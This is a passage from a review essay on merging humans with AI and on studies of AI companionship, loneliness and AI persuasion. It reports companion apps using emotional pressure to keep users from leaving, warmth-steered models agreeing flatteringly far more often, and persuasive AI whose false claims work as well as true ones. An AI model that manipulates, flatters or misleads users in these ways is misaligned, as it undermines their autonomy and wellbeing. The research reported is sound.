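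Turner and Schneider draw an optimistic conclusion about autonomy from cases like Otto's. They suggest that if the device someone needs in order to remember is part of her own cognitive system, she isn't relying on anything outside herself, so it arguably makes her more autonomous. This seems too quick, because people depend on their hearts even though their hearts are part of them. Even if the device counts as part of her mind, it can still break, and its maker can still switch it off. Counting it as part of her mind does change how serious that would be. Clark and Chalmers note that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be morally like interfering with the person, so deleting the device's records might be more like injuring her than like ending a subscription.

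### Whether the customer would survive

The extended mind concerns tools that work alongside the brain, but Susan Schneider is more worried about technology that replaces parts of it. She thinks a person who replaced enough of their brain could unintentionally end their own life. In the Financial Times, she called merging with AI "suicide for the human mind", according to Futurism's *Scientist*.

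The argument begins with essential properties, the features without which a given person would no longer exist. The translator could lose her hair and still be herself. If Merge took away an essential property, it would create a very intelligent being with her name, but she would no longer exist. Turner and Schneider describe four views of what a person is, and these views have different implications for Merge.

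| View | What the translator is | Would she survive Merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | Her living brain and body | No, because thought cannot move to another material |
| Soul theories | A nonphysical mind | Only if her soul stayed with the new system |
| Psychological theories | Her memories, beliefs and character | Perhaps, if enough of them carried over |
| No-self view | Nothing over and above her experiences | There was never anyone to survive |

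People who want to merge with AI usually say that the mind is like a program, which can run on different computers. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, while a mind exists in time and makes things happen. This objection is weak, because a defender of merging can compare the mind to a running program, which does exist in time and make things happen. Even so, a second computer running the same program wouldn't necessarily be the same person.

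Whether the new system would be conscious is a separate question. Schneider's "chip test" would examine patients who had received an artificial part in a brain area responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If they reported losing that aspect, the chip would count as made of the wrong stuff. Such reports would be strong evidence that a chip had failed, but their absence would be weaker evidence that it had worked, because a chip that copied everything the old tissue did would also copy its part in producing speech. The patient might then say she felt fine whether or not she felt anything. Turner and Schneider accept that a person and her exact functional copy would behave alike, so they think no experiment can show which view of identity is true.

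Merge takes five years, but the slow pace does not guarantee that the translator survives it. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of her neurons with an artificial one that does the same job, then another the next day, and so on until no living neurons remain. She is surely still herself after the first replacement, and no single replacement could have killed her. It does not follow that she survived them all, because the same reasoning would imply that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. The argument shows at most that there is no sharp point at which she stops existing.

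Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers similar series of cases and concludes that "Would it still be me?" may have no answer in the middle of the series, even for someone who knows everything that has happened. Parfit also thinks the question matters less than people suppose. In his best-known argument, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people. Yet the operation would have been a success if only one half had survived, so it would be odd to consider it as bad as death because both did. Parfit concludes that what matters is the continuation of psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, whatever the cause.

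Turner and Schneider treat copying as a problem for psychological theories of personal identity, because a system in the cloud could have several copies that all remembered being the same person. Parfit would accept that none of the copies need be that person, but would say that the person still has much of what people want from survival.

Parfit's view is less comforting about enhancement, because psychological connection comes in degrees. The translator is strongly connected to herself last week and hardly at all to herself at age three, although an unbroken chain of overlapping memories and intentions may link her with much of her childhood. Merging could preserve that chain and still produce a being with completely different interests, whose old memories were a tiny part of its mind. She would have about as much in common with that being as with her three-year-old self, so gradual change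 might avoid anything like a death and still preserve very little of her.

Some psychological theories require more than connection. On the narrative view, which Turner and Schneider associate with Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, a person also needs a story that makes sense of her life. SenseCam, a small camera worn round the neck, takes pictures at regular intervals that can form a visual story. Turner and Schneider suggest that this might help someone remember her past, but might also replace her own account of her life with the camera's. An AI that explained her life to her would raise the same worry without altering her brain.

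Given the disagreement, Turner and Schneider recommend what they call metaphysical humility. They would avoid implants that replace brain tissue and prefer biological enhancements, at least for now. They also want regulators to require sellers to explain the dispute about identity to customers, much as genetics counsellors talk to patients before a test. That is reasonable, though customers would mostly learn that philosophers disagree. It might help them more if clinics worked in reversible stages, so that customers and the people who knew them could decide after each stage whether to continue. Present implants raise this problem much less, because they read or stimulate living tissue without taking over its function.

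### The proposal to merge

Some technology leaders think people should merge with AI for safety. In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that a merge was probably the best case for humanity. He argued that two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict, so people and AI should be "one team". Otherwise, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He used "merge" to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun because phones were directing people's behavior.

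Connecting two parties does not by itself give them the same aims. People who share a language and a home still fight. If the AI's aims differed from the translator's, linking them would let each influence the other, and the AI would probably be better at it. Altman's argument also holds only if nearly every powerful AI merges with people, since one that did not could still become the rival he feared.

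In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, said that people communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a day. He said that an AI that could send trillions of bits per second would get bored waiting for them, and that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for it. Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore a faster connection between people and AI, which Musk suggested might reach a million bits per second in about five years. Vance's *The Merge* reports that the company is starting with paralysed patients, one of whom moves a cursor by thinking.

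A faster connection would help someone who knows what she wants to say but can't speak or type. It would help much less with understanding a superintelligence. A student with a better internet connection can download a physics textbook in a second, but she can't read it any faster. Musk himself says that having to compress ideas into a few words may help people work out what matters, and he expects people to become wordier as the connection improves.

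Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 to pursue his version of the merge, with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). The company wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. Its founders said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that they would instead add proteins to neurons to make the cells' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, compared with only a few millimetres for the most aggressive electrodes. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no existing therapy can spread widely enough across the brain. Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". Altman and other heads of AI companies expect superintelligence much sooner, so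 if they are right, the merge would come too late to protect people during the period they worry about most.

### Control inside a merged mind

If the technology did work, it is unclear what the human part of a merged mind would do. Musk says people could be a source of will. He argues that the cortex, which handles thinking and planning, is much more intelligent than the older limbic system, which he associates with basic drives, yet the cortex mostly works to satisfy the limbic system's drives for food and sex. In his view, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and in the best case a superintelligence would do the same.

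Supplying the goals would be a real contribution. A woman who commissions a house from an architect gets the house she wants even though she couldn't design it. But Musk's comparison assumes that the AI would serve its human partner, and the brain gives little reason to expect this. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI could keep running after its human partner died. If the human part added nothing that the AI needed, it would be like the mitochondrion that *Monocercomonoides* lost, and it would stay only if the AI cared about it.

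The AI might also influence the wishes it was supposed to carry out. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that fast brain interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Suppose the translator has a half-formed wish to leave her job, and the AI completes the thought and drafts a resignation letter. She might approve it without being able to tell how much of the decision was hers. The problem would be worse if the device could also alter brain activity, which Merge Labs' founders say ultrasound might do. If the AI could change what she wanted, it could satisfy her completely without taking any direction from her.

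An augmented person could keep a veto over what the technology does, but a veto works only if they have time to use it and understand what they are refusing. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge to lose out, and for the same reasons companies and armies would want to remove the delay. The person would then approve whatever the technology proposed.

If merging did preserve human control, someone who commanded a superintelligence through an implant could interfere with everyone who had not merged, and they could not stop her. Sparrow's objection to a friendly superintelligence would then apply to the translator. So merging could make people free only if it worked for nearly all of them, or if the rest had some other check on those who merged.

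Schneider's imaginary clinic sells Hive Mind, which lets customers experience the inner thoughts of people they love (Library of Congress, 2025). *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) warns that such technology might tempt people to fuse with one another, leaving fewer separate persons. A couple who shared every thought might be very close, or they might no longer be two people who could have a relationship.

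### Who would have access

Merge Labs says it wants its technology to be "accessible for anyone", and one of its founders, Sumner Norman, describes restoring lost functions and creating new ones as parts of a continuum. The company will start with medical trials. But making enough gene therapy for one adult brain costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Core Memory. The cost may fall, as the price of computers has, but a treatment that needs doctors, monitoring and replacement parts is unlikely to become as cheap as a phone.

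The Nation asks who will own the computers that run digital minds, and predicts that technology billionaires will never let ordinary people join them. This is too confident, because companies usually want more customers. A more likely danger is that many people would get access on bad terms. Turner and Schneider mention science fiction in which companies cut people off from their own implants. They also imagine employers, schools or governments requiring certain enhancements and using them to track people. A person whose memory ran on a company's servers would have even less bargaining power than Brad had with Dotori.

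The Nation is more convincing when it separates technologies that improve human life from those meant to replace it. It accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants, and traces augmentation back to the first stone tools. The distinction resembles Agar's, but it depends on the technology's purpose as well as the size of the enhancement. In May 2026 Altman said OpenAI wanted tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", and The Nation contrasts this with his earlier interest in uploading his brain.

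Musk's position has moved further. In January 2026, Olson reports, Musk still presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI. In July he said that nobody could stop the technology and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride", though he thought the risk was not zero. By October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was suggesting that humanity's serving as the biological bootloader might count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth. Altman had hoped a merge would avoid that outcome. On Musk's newer view, humanity could succeed even if people gained nothing from the superintelligence they had started.

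Others see merging as necessary. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of human and machine. If that is right, people who refuse would be at a disadvantage. Turner and Schneider note that transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, have always said enhancement should be optional. But the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil warns that people who decline won't be around for long to influence the debate. Even without a law requiring it, the translator would have to buy Merge or leave her profession if every other translator had it and her clients expected an answer within a second.

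## Randomised experiments on attachment and influence

In spring 2025, a third of 2,028 British adults said they had used AI in the past year for companionship, social contact or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. People who do this may be lonelier than others to begin with, a problem that randomised trials avoid by assigning people to different AIs at random. The survey was part of the start of one such trial, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The trial tests the worry that an AI people enjoy at first may not be good for them in the long run. This is one of the worries behind socioaffective alignment, which Kirk and several of the same colleagues had proposed earlier.

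### Setting how warm an AI is

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly an AI seeks a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, shows emotion, claims to have had experiences and gradually discloses more about itself. If a user said she had slept badly, it might say it had been worrying about her, while a relationship-avoiding AI might list common causes of insomnia.

Developers can instruct a model to be warm, but users can then persuade it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the model's internal workings with a steering vector. When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a distant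 one, then used a computer to search for the list that made the warm replies more likely when added and the distant replies more likely when subtracted.

The number by which the list is multiplied before it is added controls the model's warmth. At +1 the model was at its warmest, at −1 it was at its coldest, and at 0 it behaved as usual. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale of warmth, while models that had only received instructions shifted by about four points. The typical commercial model released in 2025 was about as warm as a model steered at 0.3, and commercial models had been getting warmer by almost a point a year on the ten-point scale, according to ratings by another AI.

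The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five settings from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether participants talked about personal matters, such as health and relationships, or about British policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 adults talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

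### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer much enjoys.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell slightly each session for the warm versions and rose slightly for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two.

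The results for wanting were different. Every week participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished, which Kirk and colleagues use as a measure of separation distress. Over the month, agreement was 6 points higher among people with a warm version of the AI than among people with a cold one. Sadness also rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. This trend is harder to interpret because most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad that something is ending without being dependent on it. But participants also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and this decline was fastest with the warm versions, which one would not expect if a friendship were deepening.

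At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. Forty-four per cent stayed. Moderately warm versions received the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so warm and cold versions did not differ on average. The questionnaires are therefore stronger evidence than the goodbyes that warmth causes attachment. People who had talked to a warm version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

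Kirk and colleagues then looked at how much each person's liking and wanting of the AI had changed. Both rose in 45 per cent of participants and fell in 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. That group includes people who had talked to the coldest version, so the figure is not the share of users made dependent by a warm AI.

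To estimate the effect of warmth itself, they used the "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. Here it is the number of people who would have to get a warm AI instead of a cold one for one extra person to show the pattern, and it equals one divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23, or about four extra people in every hundred. It fell to 11, or about nine in a hundred, when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm AI and people who discussed policy with a cold one. If the figure of 23 held for ten million users, more than 400,000 extra people would show the pattern.

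"Harm" is a strong word for this. The researchers sorted people by the direction of change, so someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly would count. The classification didn't require evidence that losing the AI would cause them serious distress, which is what dependence means here.

### Whether the attachment did people any good

The warm versions improved neither emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) nor social health (loneliness and ties to other people). People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Old friends are often less exciting than new ones but more important, so growing attachment would be less worrying if the AI had improved people's lives.

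People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed personal matters for a month were no better or worse off, and those who discussed policy were a little better off. A month of AI conversation may therefore have helped some people, but participants were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation or month-long study, so other differences between the groups could explain this. There is firmer evidence that making the AI warmer brought no lasting benefit.

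Engagement and attachment were highest at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The typical commercial model of 2025 was already close to that setting. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when a warm AI has its greatest advantage over a cold one. A company could therefore end up with a model that fosters attachment without intending to.

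Warmth also affected what people believed. Participants saw the warm versions as 14 points more like a friend and less like a tool, though on average they still leaned towards "tool". They also became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious. The steering vector changed the model's manner, which gave them no better evidence about whether it had experiences.

Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers used Llama 3.1, an open model much smaller and older than the leading ones. The participants were adults from the general population, and teenagers or people in a mental health crisis might respond differently. The researchers also fixed the timetable and paid people to keep to it. This meant participants could not talk to the AI more than required, which would have been the most obvious sign that they wanted it.

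### Why trials disagree about loneliness

Other experiments have had mixed results. Some found that chatbots relieve loneliness, some found no difference, and some found that chatbots help less than a stranger does. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in when the researchers asked about loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports that over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely on average just after a chat than just before it. In a later working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas says that the relief was comparable to that from talking to a human stranger and greater than that from watching YouTube, but that it did not build up from one session to the next.

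Trials that measure loneliness after weeks would miss this kind of relief. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

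In the same trial, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on a standard scale of social health were no better, so the improvement may have been mostly an impression. Participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, and people who saw it that way may also have been more inclined to report that it helped.

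Comparing a chatbot with a human partner is a tougher test than comparing it with a word game. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the University of British Columbia's account of its own trial, reports that 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam put students in a better mood than writing in the journal did, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

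Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, and there is little support they can give a chatbot. Folk, another of the researchers, told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human relationships. De Freitas offers other explanations. The student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, Sam may not have remembered earlier chats, and meeting another student could lead to more friends. His own results are more favourable to chatbots, but these doubts are reasonable. The setting also matters, since a new student has far more people nearby to befriend than a housebound widow does. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, accepts that companion chatbots might help people who are more isolated.

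The effects of the amount of use are harder to study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Phang and colleagues describe the larger project on the emotional use of ChatGPT that included this trial and supplied its methods for detecting emotional cues in conversations. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Since no group went without a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

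In a four-week randomised experiment by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers assigned only the topic and whether people typed or spoke, and participants chose how much time to spend. Someone going through a divorce during the study might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, without either causing the other.

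The two large trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations, but their findings can both be true because they used different comparisons. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations led to less emotional dependence than free conversation, in which people talked about whatever they liked. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations led to more reliance than conversations about policy. Free conversation may include a good deal of personal talk, while policy debates include very little.

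The trials suggest that a chatbot can relieve loneliness, at least briefly, and that another person can offer more. A chatbot could still be better than nothing. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness app became less lonely than students who received no help. Receiving no help is closer to the situation of someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

Li's explanation also points to a risk, because if people want to give care, a company can design a companion that pretends to need it. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a test with members of the general public, such tactics kept people engaged for longer. Users might feel needed even though, unless the companion really has feelings, they aren't caring for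 anyone.

### Closeness and the label

People may also feel differently about the same words depending on who they think wrote them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested this on 492 students at German universities. The students spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to set questions with a partner they believed was live. Either students in a laboratory or an AI playing invented students had actually written the partner's answers beforehand. Afterwards, the participants chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt.

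When all participants believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI (4.5 on average) than to the real students (3.9). With small talk there was no clear difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. The AI could disclose so much partly because it made everything up, whereas a real student might hesitate to tell a stranger about a painful break-up.

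Kleinert and colleagues then told other participants that their partner was an AI. These participants felt less close to their partner, at 3.7 against 4.2, whether an AI or a student had written the answers, but their closeness still increased during the exchange. A rule requiring AI to identify itself would therefore reduce the AI's appeal without removing it. The people in Kirk's trial also became attached to something they knew was a machine.

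The real students were at a disadvantage, though, because they had written their answers in advance and could not ask follow-up questions or pick up on jokes, which is much of what makes a conversation feel close. The personal exchanges also used answers from only six students and six AI characters, so the result might differ with more talkative students.

### Persuasion beyond the best humans

An AI can influence people through argument as well as attachment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well leading AI models and people could change opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

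The human persuaders had considerable advantages. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows the average change in opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
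|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. They did not become significantly more persuasive.

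The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

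In a separate experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. Participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen to about 2 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

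### What this means for autonomy

Someone who changes her mind for good reasons keeps her autonomy. A woman who opposes a new bypass might come to support it after an AI tells her how many people have died on the existing road. If the figures are right and she has weighed them, she is forming her own judgement with better information.

But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The number of false claims a partner made was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up. So the woman might have changed her mind just as readily if the figures had been wrong. She would still have thought about the bypass, but the soundness of her conclusion would have depended on whoever built and instructed the AI.

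She would also have had little chance to check the assistant's claims, since nobody can look up 37 of them in a quarter of an hour. Someone who can't answer an argument may feel obliged to accept it. A slower assistant that made fewer claims would give her more time to think. Companies might build one for users who asked for it, but a campaign that wanted her vote would have no reason to use it.

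An AI that persuades better than experts also gives power to the people who control it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich organisations may get the best systems, and that even if everybody had them, developers could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help a small charity compete with a large one. In Pettit's terms, a company whose power nobody could check would dominate its users even if its assistant were honest.

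"Superhuman" here means more persuasive than the people tested, in typed conversations between strangers, not irresistible. Most of the change in opinion wore off. But someone who uses an assistant every day could hear the same argument again before forgetting it, and might trust the assistant more than they would a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss moral dilemmas and donations with the AI during the month. Those results could show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, but the researchers have left them for a separate paper.

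A warm companion might also weaken someone's judgement simply by agreeing with them. When Kirk and colleagues steered their model from very cold to very warm, its score on a test of flattering agreement rose from 37 to 89 per cent. If the woman's companion agreed with everything she said about the bypass, she would keep her opinion but lose a chance to find out if it was wrong.

### From weeks to years

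A month-long experiment can show a first impression fading, which a single-session experiment can't, but it is too short to show where the effect settles. In Kirk's trial, the warm AI's lead in engagement shrank by about a third of a point per session. At that rate, the cold versions would have overtaken the warm ones in another two or three weeks, but the decline might equally have levelled off.

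Longer trials would be hard to run. Over several years, many participants would drop out, try other chatbots, lose someone close to them or start a new relationship. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers assign people an AI companion for a decade to test whether it harmed their marriages. Year-long surveys cover more of people's lives, but they usually lack random assignment.

The trial is also harder to apply to more capable models because it gave everyone at +1 the same warmth, which many found excessive. A more capable system could notice when someone was put off, become more reserved, and find the manner that kept that person coming back. People's dislike of excessive warmth would then give them little protection. In persuasion, by contrast, producing more claims may eventually stop helping, since people can only read so fast. A stronger model would then have to choose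 better claims for each person, and these experiments can't show how much more persuasive that would make it.

Short trials with modest models are therefore better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. If a small, fixed model can lead some people to want more of something they enjoy less, a stronger one designed to keep their attention probably could too. But a stronger model might do harm over ten years even if a small one does none in a month. Similarly, Sam did not make students less lonely, but a far more capable companion might, especially if it remembered them for years and encouraged them to make friends.

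## Long-term surveys and conversation records of AI users

The experiments on attachment lasted a few weeks, but many people have talked to the same chatbots for years. Researchers can survey these people over time in ordinary life, and companies have records of what they typed. Neither source involves random assignment, so both show less about causes than the experiments do.

### A year on Character.AI

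*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors or romantic partners, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how much they used the chatbots for companionship, how freely they confided in them and how intensively they used them, based on time spent chatting and questions about routine and feelings. By a rough measure, fondness for the chatbots was more common than dependence on them. In the first survey, users on average agreed that they would be sorry to lose the chatbots (5.0 on a seven-point scale) but leaned towards disagreeing that they felt out of touch without them (3.5).

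People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. A year later, they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how much they had done both at the start. Someone one standard deviation above average in early intensity was about 0.3 standard deviations higher on both measures. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the end, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. So some people may drift into an AI relationship without looking for one, which makes it hard to say when they consented to it.

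The links with well-being were much weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions, including ones about mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life. Early use had no detectable direct link with well-being a year later. They found only an indirect link. People who used chatbots more at the start also used them more at the end, and people who used them more at the end had slightly lower well-being. The indirect effect was −0.03 standard deviations for intensity (about a twentieth of a point on the seven-point scale) and −0.02 for confiding. For companionship, it was −0.02 when the researchers classified people's own descriptions of their chatbots, and −0.01, which was not statistically significant, when people rated their companionship use themselves.

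Zhang and colleagues think chatbots may displace human company. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. For intensity of use, multiplying these two associations (−0.17 and 0.14) gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. The total association between intensity and well-being was about −0.08, so time with people accounts for between a quarter and a third of it. The researchers conclude that less time with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The rest of the association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero.

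The figures also don't show that chatbots caused any of this, because the later survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all at once. Suppose a woman's marriage broke down two months before that survey. She might be seeing fewer friends, feeling worse and talking to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot had caused none of her troubles. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier would not help, because she was still happily married then. The first survey also didn't ask about time spent with people, so nobody knows whether heavy users had started seeing people less or had always seen few.

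Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing problem by simulating how much people had used chatbots between the two surveys. The association with lower well-being remained, but it weakened as the simulated use came closer to what people had reported at the start. We would expect this weakening if much of the association reflected how people were living at the time of the second survey.

The other difficulty is that 63 per cent of the original participants did not return. Many had left the website that recruited them. But intensive chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the study may have lost many of those for whom heavy use was going well. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from differences they did not measure.

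### Whether loneliness comes first

More frequent surveys can show more about the order of events. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. In each survey, 26 to 30 per cent had recently used a chatbot socially, which could mean seeking its company or asking it for advice about a life decision.

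People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People whose use had increased then tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. Isolation and chatbot use could therefore each increase the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the second finding the more surprising and important one.

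The second finding is less certain because it rests on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant fall in connection. Feelings of isolation may change faster than a person's wider sense of connection, or the result on the single question may have been a fluke. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

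The researchers also asked about events that might have caused both loneliness and chatbot use. Break-ups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the pattern. Depression that developed gradually could still explain it.

Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The Finnish university calls the work one of the first long-term studies of cause and effect in this area. But in 18 interviews the researchers also carried out, users of AI companions often said they had turned to these apps during loneliness, grief or a break-up. People in that state might write sadder posts whether or not they had a chatbot,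 so a convincing comparison would need people going through similar troubles without one.

### Users who seem to benefit

An average can hide the fact that some people benefit and others suffer. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for distinct groups in a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them through general-purpose assistants. They used a statistical method to sort people by their pattern of answers about how useful and enriching they found the AI, how close they felt to it, and whether they thought it could feel.

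The researchers settled on five groups of users. The most attached group made up 6.5 per cent of the sample, or about 30 people, and was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale. The loneliest group, averaging about 4.1, was the 8 per cent who felt least close to their AI and treated it most like an object. One would expect the opposite if attachment to AI generally went with isolation.

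The survey is weak evidence that attachment helps, though. The five groups accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness, and a single survey can't show whether people were less lonely before they met their AI. It also included only active users, so it may have missed people who quit because their companion made them miserable.

Group membership was far more closely related to whether people said the AI made them feel connected and cared for, accounting for 34 per cent of the variation in their answers. But Sahandi and Banks had formed the groups partly from answers about closeness to the AI, so some of this relationship was almost guaranteed. People who feel close to a chatbot may also still lack practical help, such as someone to drive them to hospital.

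Even the most attached group averaged 3.9 out of 7, just below the midpoint, when asked whether their AI could have feelings. People can therefore become close to a machine without being convinced that it feels anything. This group also rated their AI as more useful than any other group did. Someone who first opened an assistant to plan meals could come to see it as a companion and still find it just as useful.

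How people see a chatbot may depend on what they bring to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked once a week to a plain chatbot built for the study. By the third week, their views of it had moved close to their views of their own companions. If it is largely users who turn a chatbot into a companion, a rule that covered only apps sold for companionship would miss many of these relationships.

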